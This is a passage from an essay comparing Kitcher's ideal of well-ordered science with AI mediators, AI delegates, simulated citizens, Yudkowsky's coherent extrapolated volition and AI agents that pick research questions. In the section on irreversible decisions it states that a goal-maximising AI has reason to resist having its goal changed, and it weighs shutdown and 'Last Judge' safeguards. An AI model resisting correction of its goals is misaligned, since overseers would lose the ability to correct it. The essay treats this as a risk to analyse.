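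Private money had shaped this choice long before OpenAI made it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that a businessman had set up, included the problem in a list of seven and offered $1 million for each solution. Mathematicians chose the list, so OpenAI took on a question that experts already considered important, and Polanyi would probably not have objected. The problem probably suited the company for other reasons too. Solving a famous problem is good advertising for an AI system, and a computer can check a proof, which it can't do for a proposed school reform.

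Ideal deliberators might well have approved, since Kitcher expects them to fund some questions out of curiosity. OpenAI was entitled to use its machines this way, and it published the result. But nobody had to consider what else 10,000 agents could have done in those 88 hours. If anything was lost, it was work on whatever question would have come next on a public list of priorities, and without such a list nobody can identify that question.

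The project also led to a dispute about the origin of the company's method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival AI company. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Even if OpenAI is right, researchers who rely on a company's AI tools have to trust the company with their unfinished ideas, and that company may have enough computing power to finish them first.

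## AI mediators and simulated citizens as substitutes for deliberation

Kitcher opposes carrying out his full procedure with a whole population partly because people's time is valuable. Large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise and play the part of a described person, might reduce the time needed in two ways. They can help real people deliberate, for instance by drafting statements that a group might agree on, while citizens still supply the opinions and can reject the result. They can also stand in for people, so that citizens deliberate less or not at all, but then the result is useful only if it matches what the citizens would have thought.

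### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German theorist of public discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each member of a group writes a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model turns these opinions into many candidate statements for the group, perhaps 32. Another model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the statements. The system then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings as ballots and shows the group the statements that do best.

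The members rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements and runs another simulated election. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The election uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and has a rule for breaking the cycles that can arise in majority voting. Like Kitcher's fallback vote, it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose three people score statements A and B out of 10. Two score A at 7 and B at 6, and the third scores A at 0 and B at 8. A wins by two rankings to one, although B has the higher total, 20 to 14. An earlier version of the system could add up predicted scores, but Tessler and colleagues warn that people might then exaggerate their feelings to gain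 influence.

### The 2024 trial and its makers' later assessment

The researchers published their main trial in 2024. Groups of up to five people in Britain gave their opinions, and human mediators wrote statements to compare with the AI's. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that the trial had more than 5,700 participants and that over 56% preferred the AI's statements. That is a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no preference. The AI was much faster, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes.

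Groups were less divided after the process than before. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. On a panel about research priorities, that extra weight could help the few members with a painful disease, who would be outnumbered in Kitcher's fallback vote.

In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues suggest how the system might work for much larger groups. They would divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find a common statement at each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results. Residents could check the statements at every level. Nobody has shown that this works, and a statement that satisfies 1,000 people may have little content. The system's predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English,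 and participants might misstate their opinions once real decisions depended on the outcome. The makers intend the statements as proposals for people to discuss, not as binding policy.

The trial also left out tutoring. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) points out that the trial's topics included immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage, which participants had probably encountered before. Far fewer people could write a useful paragraph on dark matter. The paper proposes giving everyone the same briefing and then letting each person question a chatbot about it before the group deliberates.

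A chatbot could steer people as easily as a human tutor could. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests for this by comparing how chatbots change users' views with how four large American deliberative polls changed their participants' views. A chatbot that pushed people in a very different direction from the polls would deserve suspicion. But the polls covered democratic reform, energy and AI, among other issues, so the comparison can't show whether a chatbot overstates the value of particle physics.

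### Whether agreement is the right aim

The Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will endorse, and some critics think this is the wrong goal. Zaghouani reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves. According to Volpe, Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. Other critics worry that such systems replace political conflict with well-crafted text.

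An experiment with AI agents supports part of this worry. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents represented invented people and wrote rules for large groups of cooperating AI systems. In 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Real people argue more than these agents did, but they too can agree that research should "help those in greatest need" without agreeing to take any money from astronomy.

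Kitcher's deliberators also look for a list everyone can accept, so Volpe's objection applies to them. But they are better protected against empty agreement because each outcome on their list has a weight. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could instead report where a group agrees and where it still disagrees. That would be more useful to a research funder than a statement everyone likes, since the funder could put the remaining disagreements to a vote.

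### Delegates that deliberate for their owners

Some systems need people only at the start. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI delegate that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The delegate can then join discussions without telling the user beforehand. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the group, and ranks everyone's proposals. The site picks a winner by the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever someone changes a ranking. Users can correct anything their delegate has written.

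The delegates' opinions were suspiciously similar. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that delegates wrote on their own began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions varied more when delegates had first interviewed their owners about the topic, though there were only 33 of these. Longer notes about an owner did not make the opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the underlying model's default position on a topic fills in whatever the notes leave out.

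Owners could have corrected this, but only eight of the 91 users whose delegates submitted opinions revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with the opinions, but many probably never looked at them. This is a serious weakness, because the main advantage of delegates over a simulation is that their owners can correct them.

Low and colleagues also can't tell whether owners change their minds when their delegates deliberate. If owners learn nothing from the deliberation, delegation does not reduce the public ignorance that worries Keren.

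Anthis and colleagues have some evidence on this from 746 Americans. Each person divided a budget among four AI-policy priorities before and after three procedures: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending a delegate to a similar discussion, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. On average, people moved 15.4% of their budget after taking part themselves and 13.9% after sending a delegate. The experiment had no group that simply answered twice, so some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single system.

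How much influence a delegate had depended on its instructions. The researchers measured this in thousands of discussions among delegates for invented people, by comparing each person's preferred budget with the group's final one:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person wanted for priority i and gᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the group chose four equal shares, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

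In one version of the experiment, the final budget was on average 75% similar to what a person wanted when they had a delegate in the group, and 69% similar when they did not. Telling the delegate to state exact figures increased the similarity by about 2.5 percentage points, and longer messages and a less cooperative manner also increased the delegate's influence. Confident people could therefore gain an advantage through their instructions, even though they never speak. Organisers could remove part of this advantage by limiting message length and requiring every delegate to state its figures.

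### How well simulated people answer surveys

A simulation goes further than a delegate because it can represent people without their knowledge. To replace a panel, it has to reproduce both what people think now and how their views would change. Researchers have mostly tested whether simulations reproduce people's current views.

The results depend heavily on the method. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built "twins" of real Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for simulations that used only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2.

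A research funder needs group averages more than individual answers, but the twins did little better on those. Their error in estimating the average was about what a survey of ten people would typically have. A mini-public of 100 would normally do much better, and its members could also explain their answers.

Simulated people did better in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2026 with a newer model). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans, who also completed surveys, for about two hours each. Simulations based on both the interviews and the surveys matched 72.8% of people's answers to other questions in a standard social survey. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers. Simulations based only on demographic facts matched 60.4%, hardly better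 than always guessing the most common answer (59.3%).

A detailed account of someone's life can greatly help a simulation predict their answers to ordinary survey questions, but it did not help in games where people decided how to share real money. These games are closer than surveys to dividing a research budget, because being generous costs the giver money. Park and colleagues found that the simulations behaved more like calculating egoists than the participants did, which is a serious flaw in a substitute for deliberators who are supposed to care about one another's needs.

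Surveys can also miss wishes that nobody thought to ask about. If endometriosis is not among the options, neither a person nor a simulation can choose it. Free-text answers would let new topics appear, but Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, found them in only 11 of 53 simulation studies. Even with free text, the model could only draw on what people have already written, and they have written little about neglected problems.

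### The Korean reactor poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after it had studied the arguments, and after a three-day session. Among members who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% in the second and 59.2% in the third.

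Although these figures were stable, the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end. Support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the poll with six language models. For each model they created 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records, using age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens chose a side, read short summaries of both cases and chose again. They then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side. The last column comes from a separate run in which each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier statements.

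| | At the start | After the information | After discussion | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

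The models started between 29% and 89%, and all six ended with a majority for halting, the opposite of the real result. Yet all six answered correctly when the researchers asked them directly what the panel had recommended. A government relying on any of these simulations would have misjudged what an informed panel wanted.

The last column shows that the discussion made little difference. Between 14% and 35% of the simulated citizens changed sides during the debate, depending on the model, and between 12% and 35% did so when they could not see anyone else's words. The final results of the two runs differed by at most 9 points. Most of the changes must therefore have come from something other than the discussion, such as generating more text about the issue. In a related experiment, repeating a question changed 16% of one model's answers.

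Jang and colleagues also gave the simulated citizens an argument against their position and varied its stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 75% switched sides when the argument had no named source, but only 18% did when told it came from another participant. These simulated citizens would therefore be poor at the exchange stage of Kitcher's procedure, which depends on participants listening to each other.

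The problem was not visible in the transcripts. In the related experiment, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on most measures of discussion quality as groups in which many people did. An official who read a polite, well-argued simulated debate could not tell that its outcome was wrong.

The test was harsh in some respects. It gave the models only five facts about each person, switched off their step-by-step reasoning and replaced a three-day session with a few short messages. Several of the models were small and cheap. Stronger models given two-hour interviews might do better, but the simulations that performed well in surveys have not been comparably tested on how people change their minds.

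Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, found similar problems with five older models and an American deliberative poll of 526 people. After deliberating, the real participants became slightly less hostile to the opposing party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading the same balanced briefing, participants simulated with GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. With three other models hostility fell by 1.0 to 1.4 points, and with the fifth it hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect because only the real participants had group discussions. But GPT-5.1's simulated participants became 0.75 points less hostile after reading articles about pasta, gardening and chess, so the changes can't all be responses to the arguments.

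A simulation that matched these polls perfectly would still predict only what real people conclude after a few days of study. Better models would therefore not remove Larroulet Philippi's doubt that anyone can know what ideal citizens would choose.

### Which steps AI could perform

Simulated citizens could cover nearly all of Kitcher's procedure, though they have performed badly so far. Each of the other tools covers only part of it.

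| Tool | Steps it could perform | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot tutor | Tutoring | It may steer people's views |
| Habermas Machine | Exchange of views and wording of a shared list | Its statements carry no weights |
| Habermolt | Recording wishes, then drafting and ranking shared statements | Owners rarely check their delegates |
| Delegates that divide a budget | Recording wishes and agreeing on weights | Influence depends on the owner's instructions |
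| Simulated citizens | In principle, everything from initial wishes to the final vote | They don't change their minds as people do |

None of these tools estimates whether a research project will succeed, so the deliberators would still need experts. Any computer can easily calculate the arbitrator's sum once it has the weights and probabilities.

There seems to be no published case of using an AI mediator, delegate or simulated citizen to set research priorities. The nearest example is Recursive Public, a project described in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024). Participants posted short statements about AI on Polis, a website where people vote anonymously on one another's statements, and the project used AI to summarise the results. This produced a list of priorities for AI policy, one of which the participants then discussed in depth. But they were choosing topics for policy discussion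 and did not have to divide money between fields of research. The budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues did require trade-offs, but these were also within AI policy. One of its topics set new medical treatments against tighter control of AI in biology, but did not involve choosing between diseases.

A funder could try the more promising tools at little risk by adding them to a real panel. Members could question both human experts and a chatbot, use an AI mediator to find out where they disagree, and then set their own weights in private. The same panel could test a simulation. Researchers would build it from the members' first answers and record its predictions before deliberation began, so that nobody could adjust the model to fit the result.

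## Well-ordered science and extrapolated volition compared

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and then act on the answer. This is far more ambitious than simulating a panel of citizens. Yudkowsky does not mention Kitcher, but both judge what should happen by an imagined decision instead of people's present opinions. Kitcher uses the imagined decision to criticise research agendas, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would carry it out.

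### What the AI would extrapolate

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he were better informed.

The AI would model people as they would be if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". To illustrate the third change, suppose Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but claims that Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of Fred's volition. The fourth change is included because people form their views partly by dealing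 with one another.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and muddle is how much they contradict one another. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. For box B the distance is short, since Fred would agree as soon as someone opened it.

### Where wishes conflict

A wish is coherent if many people's extrapolated volitions clearly agree on it and few strongly oppose it. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose the AI scored strength from 0 to 10 and multiplied it by each group's share of the population. If the 60% had a strength of 1 and the 10% had a strength of 8, the majority would score 0.6 and the minority 0.8, whereas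 the majority would win on Kitcher's final ballot.

The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Where wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should fail visibly and safely.

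Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules before finishing the essay. He had come to fear that an AI that always had to compromise would be stuck with its programmers' early mistakes, so he wanted to let a strong enough agreement replace the whole procedure. He calls extrapolated volition an "initial dynamic", a starting point for finding out what humanity would want instead. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account that Yudkowsky helped to write, keeps the idea of restraint. If people agree that they don't want to be killed but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own toppings.

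### Why Yudkowsky would not write values down

Yudkowsky argues against the seemingly simpler approach of giving the AI a short list of moral principles, because such lists make sense only to minds that already share hundreds of human drives. An AI that followed ten principles perfectly would ignore everything else people care about, and might keep them safe by taking away their liberty.

A list would also preserve its authors' errors. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks programming an AI to value glorious death in battle. Yudkowsky refuses to include even a bill of rights, because he expects he would make mistakes in at least three out of ten rights. He hopes extrapolated humanity would write a better one.

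His other reason is fairness, since whoever happens to program the AI has no special right to decide for everyone. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them not to trust their present values and to consult the whole world, so he thinks he should do the same.

### The theory behind both ideals

Both ideals draw on the full-information theory, an older theory on which what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew what her options were really like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Marrying him would not benefit her. Mill inspired the theory, and Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Peter Railton developed versions of it. Kitcher's doubts about objective welfare bring him close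 to these philosophers.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires determine a person's good should improve the desires first. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because it helps the watch track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires create their good, better desires have no independent fact to track. Sobel answers that information lets people respond to what an option is really like. Someone comparing ice creams should cleanse their palate between flavours, even if the best flavour for them is the one they like most.

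This answer works well for Kitcher's tutoring, which only adds information. It works less well for Yudkowsky's proposal, because making Fred less hateful changes his character as well as what he knows.

Connie Rosati, whose work Norlin (1995) reviews, raises another objection. A fully informed adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless remark hurts people, but an actual person who lacks empathy may have no reason to care what the adviser recommends. Kitcher's considerate deliberators may be just as remote from a selfish citizen. He can reply that they are choosing fairly for a society, not defining that citizen's own good. Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate very different lives and still have a settled personality from which to compare them. This doubt matters less for a research budget, because deliberators can compare a malaria vaccine with a dementia treatment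 without living every life they might affect.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) calls the full-information approach unworkable. One of Sobel's objections is that a person's informed wishes change over time, so there may be many ideal versions of them who disagree. Another is that an ideal version might find ordinary life so limited that it would recommend death. In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 applied these objections to Yudkowsky's proposal. They suggested a parliament in which many extrapolated versions of one person vote and bargain. This would deal with the disagreement, but they were less sure that it would stop the versions from recommending death.

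In the comments on that article, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky adds that people should judge their possible experiences by their current values. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think it wonderful, but he doesn't count that as a reason to give him any. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which new desires are discoveries and which are more like addictions.

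### The two ideals side by side

| | Well-ordered science | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes count | In 2001, one society's citizens; in 2011, all humans, including future ones | All humans now alive |
| What idealisation adds | Knowledge of research and concern for others | Knowledge, better thinking and the character people wish they had |
| How disagreement ends | A shared list if possible, otherwise a vote | Action where wishes agree, restraint where they conflict |
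| Result | A research agenda, its moral limits and its applications | A goal for a very powerful AI |
| Who works it out | People, with expert forecasts | The AI |
| Whether people can correct it | Mostly, at the next budget | Perhaps not, once the AI is running |

Yudkowsky's group includes infants and isolated tribes. Animals, the dead and future people would count only if the extrapolated wishes of the living favoured including them. Arbital defends this as the simplest group for everyone to agree on, partly because the dead can't protest at being left out. A commenter there replies that people could argue just as well for including everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their influence. The reply is fair, because future people can't protest either and Kitcher's 2011 version still gives them a voice.

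The most important difference is that Kitcher requires concern for others, while Yudkowsky's AI would find only as much of it as people have or wish to have. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of humanity turns out to be selfish and would let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings. He considers this a real possibility but won't build in altruism to prevent it, because the programmers would then be choosing the answer.

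Arbital proposes that the AI check the result against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If those wishes were against it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if given unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes were against the second result too, the AI would shut down. This check protects potential victims, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. Kitcher avoids this problem by making his deliberators considerate from the start, but they then represent inconsiderate people less faithfully.

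Restraint is also harder for a research council than for an AI. In the hypothetical choice between malaria, dementia and dark matter, an AI might find wide agreement on the malaria vaccine but none on which project to fund second, and leave that decision to people. Kitcher needs a vote because the council has to decide, and even keeping the money is a decision that may harm patients.

### Objections that apply to both

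Larroulet Philippi doubts that anyone can predict what ideal citizens would choose. That doubt applies at least as strongly to predicting what all of humanity would choose after long reflection. Yudkowsky answers that the AI wouldn't need every detail. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would support a proposal, and that could be enough for emergencies. His answer is plausible for wishes that nearly everyone shares, but people would have no way to check the AI's prediction. When six language models misjudged the South Korean reactor panel, researchers could compare them with the real panel, but there is no panel of people who have thought for centuries to compare the AI's prediction with.

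The answer may also depend on how someone specifies the idealisation. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. If full information includes reading the novel, an altruist's ideal self is an egoist. The altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Carlsmith sees no independent truth about values that could settle which description is right.

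Magnus's worry that curiosity depends on the order of the lessons is a milder version of this problem. The order might change the astronomy budget, whereas different ways of extrapolating an entire mind could lead to completely different futures. Yudkowsky would let programmers try about three definitions at most, because anyone who tried many could pick the result they liked.

Yudkowsky largely agrees with Keren that a hypothetical decision doesn't bind people. He says extrapolated volition has "no moral authority" and that he would feel no duty to change his opinions to match it. But the AI would act on it anyway, whereas a health minister who appeals to ideal deliberators still has to persuade a parliament.

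### When nobody can reverse the decision

A government that neglects malaria research can fund more of it the next year. Some harm will remain, since patients will have died and research teams may have dispersed, but critics can see the results and voters can demand a change. An AI that maximises a fixed goal, however, has a reason to resist having that goal changed, because a new goal would make the old one less likely to be achieved.

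Suppose each ideal has a 5% chance of going badly wrong, and each bad year does one unit of harm. If voters correct a bad research agenda after four years, the expected harm is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units. If a bad AI goal lasts 1,000 years, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. The AI's chance of error would have to be 1 in 5,000 to bring its expected harm down to 0.2 units. These figures assume that a bad year does the same harm in both cases, but a bad year under the AI would be much worse than a bad year of research funding.

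Yudkowsky had thought about this risk. His AI would look for decisions that people would later regret, and it would change course in advance. Before the final launch, the programmers could switch it off but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

These precautions have weaknesses. The AI would predict regret with the same method that determined its goal, so one flaw could make both wrong. The judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000. And if the judge could give detailed corrections, one person's values would begin to replace humanity's.

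Yudkowsky could say that any permanent goal carries this risk, and that his goal at least includes a way to replace itself. That is a good argument against giving an AI a fixed list of values, but not for launching one that pursues extrapolated volition. Arbital describes extrapolated volition as too difficult for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that performs limited tasks. Kitcher's ideal can be useful even if it shows only that malaria receives far too little money. An AI acting on its own would need a much more complete answer, so the same uncertainty is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's proposal than to Kitcher's.

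### Critics since 2025

Some recent critics deny that humanity has a hidden common will. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would eventually agree if they had enough information and time. They cite Yudkowsky as an example of this assumption, and point to evidence that many disagreements survive education and reflection. In their view, societies hold together through courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise, so AI developers should help people live with their differences. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and others had already cited Yudkowsky and the Habermas Machine when criticising the search for an objective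 that "everyone's better self would endorse".

The best reply is that extrapolated volition needs agreement on only some questions. Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can resolve some disputes and that people widely condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. An AI could act on those points and leave the rest alone. However, Yudkowsky expects considerably more agreement, because he thinks knowledge removes many disputes and goodwill adds up across groups while hatreds cancel out. The evidence of lasting disagreement is a good reason not to rely on that prediction. It is a weaker objection to Kitcher's proposal, because his deliberators can vote when they disagree.

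Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also object to following people's preferences, but their reason is that people often reward flattery and falsehood. They want every AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let values vary only within those limits. Honesty would rule out even a helpful lie, such as exaggerating a drug's benefits so that a patient keeps taking it. By the same rule, an AI tutor couldn't overstate the chance of finding dark matter to win support for a worthwhile project.

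A defender of extrapolation can answer that Kazeev and Phan already extrapolate modestly, since they justify their floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. Whoever writes the floor today could also get it wrong, as Yudkowsky feared he would with a bill of rights. This reply succeeds against a permanent floor. But as long as people can still correct an AI, they can test its honesty and accuracy now, which they can't do with a prediction of humanity's reflective wishes. The floor leaves most of the research agenda undecided, since an honest and lawful AI could favour research on either malaria or dementia.

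Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, prefer many centres of oversight, with users and communities choosing the goals that AI systems pursue for them. Yudkowsky could reply that extrapolated humanity might choose the same arrangement. He starts with a collective decision because the collective can later hand power to individuals, whereas individuals acting separately could not redesign the whole system. Still, several centres offer protection that doesn't depend on predicting anyone's wishes, because if one adopts a bad goal, the others can notice and carry on without it.

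## AI systems that choose research questions

Some AI systems already choose research questions on a small scale, though none acts on humanity's extrapolated volition. A person usually still sets the topic or goal. The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, works within a subfield that its user names, and Google's AI co-scientist pursues goals that scientists give it. People also tend to decide which results to share. Developers selected the most promising work by a later version of The AI Scientist before submitting it to a workshop.

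Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates the decisions of where to look, which question to ask, and which results to publish. In the experiment, a person set the area in a sentence or two and an AI agent chose the question. Fujimura reported all five final runs rather than selecting the best.

### What the agents chose

The agent was an ordinary coding assistant with long written instructions. It listed recent technologies, looked for problems outside computer science that they might help solve, and wrote at least 12 questions. It discarded those it could not answer with public data, and a second AI model criticised the best five. The agent then chose one question, carried out the study on a laptop and wrote a paper. Choosing the topic took between 33 and 72 minutes.

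Over the five runs, the agents wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, though similar ones recurred. Seventeen were on the environment, 14 on disasters and water, and 12 on food and agriculture. There were seven each on health, on transport and welfare, and on resources and materials. The rest were on public administration (six), energy (four) and cultural heritage (three).

The five questions they selected covered a much narrower range of topics. One was about changes in tree cover, one about the chance of several places getting too hot at once, one about the diversity of Swiss crops, and two about wetlands. None was about health. Four of the five used the same kind of satellite data, although no run had access to another's output.

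Fujimura attributes this partly to the procedure, which required a recent technology with open outputs and public data to check the answer against. One agent gave its second-highest score to a question about detecting faint bird calls, then dropped it because the necessary software was not accessible. The procedure would also exclude a disease with no public records, however much suffering it caused.

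The scoring rule also limited the role of importance. The agent rated each candidate from 1 to 5 for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability, and added up the scores. A question with 5 for impact and 2 for everything else would total 13, and would lose to one with 3 for everything, which would total 15. Kitcher's arbitrator has no reason to prefer a question for being non-obvious.

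### A few sentences of instructions

While developing the system, Fujimura ran it 13 times and kept changing the instructions. Four of those runs show how far the topics moved.

| Run | Area in the instructions | AI model | Main subject of the candidates | Study chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI and tools for it (9 of 16) | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
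| 6 | Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | AI behaviour and research practice (16 of 19) | Whether AI agents check welcome results less carefully |
| 10 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | GPT-6.1-sol | Computer systems (9 of 15) | Savings from storing intermediate results |
| 11 | Any field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | GPT-6.1-sol | Societal problems (14 of 15) | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, in drinking water |

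The last two runs are the best comparison because they used the same model. But Fujimura also changed other parts of the instructions between them, so the new hint may not explain the whole shift. Fujimura calls the results observations rather than controlled comparisons.

Some influences were accidental. In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage and similar topics, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage. In run 13, Claude Opus 5.5, instructed in Japanese, wrote 14 of its 15 candidates about Japanese institutions and data, while GPT-6.1-sol, also instructed in Japanese, wrote none. Whoever writes the instructions therefore shapes the research agenda, perhaps without meaning to, and so does the company that trains the model.

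### Skill at experiments and authority over aims

AI systems are becoming very good at designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests these two skills but not the ability to pick interesting problems, which its definition of research taste also includes. It compares 20 models with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight problems in AI research. A separate coding agent ran all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

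Models have done less well at judging which projects deserve support. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing between proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) also considers humans better at identifying important questions, not merely tractable ones. The forum post *TastyBench* distinguishes "strategic" taste, which includes choosing the problem, from "tactical" taste in designing experiments.

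The gap in strategic taste may close soon, but that would not settle who should decide what is worth knowing. In the arbitrator's sum, the deliberators set the weight of each outcome, and better experiments raise its probability. If an AI's skill doubled the chance of a dementia treatment in the invented example, dementia would displace dark matter, even though no citizen had changed their mind about the value of either. The agenda should respond to skill in this way. But an AI that moved dementia up because it judged memory loss to be worse than ignorance about galaxies would be making a judgment that belongs to the citizens.

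### The argument from Kitcher's definition

Kitcher's 2001 definition seems to let an AI take the citizens' role too. According to *Organizing Inquiry*, science is perfectly well ordered when a society's institutions "invariably lead" to the research, moral limits and applications that ideal deliberators would choose. The definition does not specify who makes the decisions, so if an AI reliably chose what the deliberators would choose, a society that followed it would have well-ordered science without consulting its citizens.

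Kitcher's definition requires research to match the ideal agenda "invariably", so an AI that matched it one year by luck would not qualify. It would have to keep matching as discoveries changed what people wanted to know. Nobody could confirm the match, and simulated citizens have failed to reproduce even the verdict of a real panel. The definition allows an AI that met this requirement to choose research questions, but that gives governments no grounds for trusting a particular AI.

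Kitcher also restricts how a society may arrive at its research agenda. He describes a "problem of false consciousness", in which a society has the agenda that informed citizens would want, but only because the agenda's supporters gave the public misleading reasons for it. His example is the Human Genome Project, and he says that well-ordered science excludes such cases.

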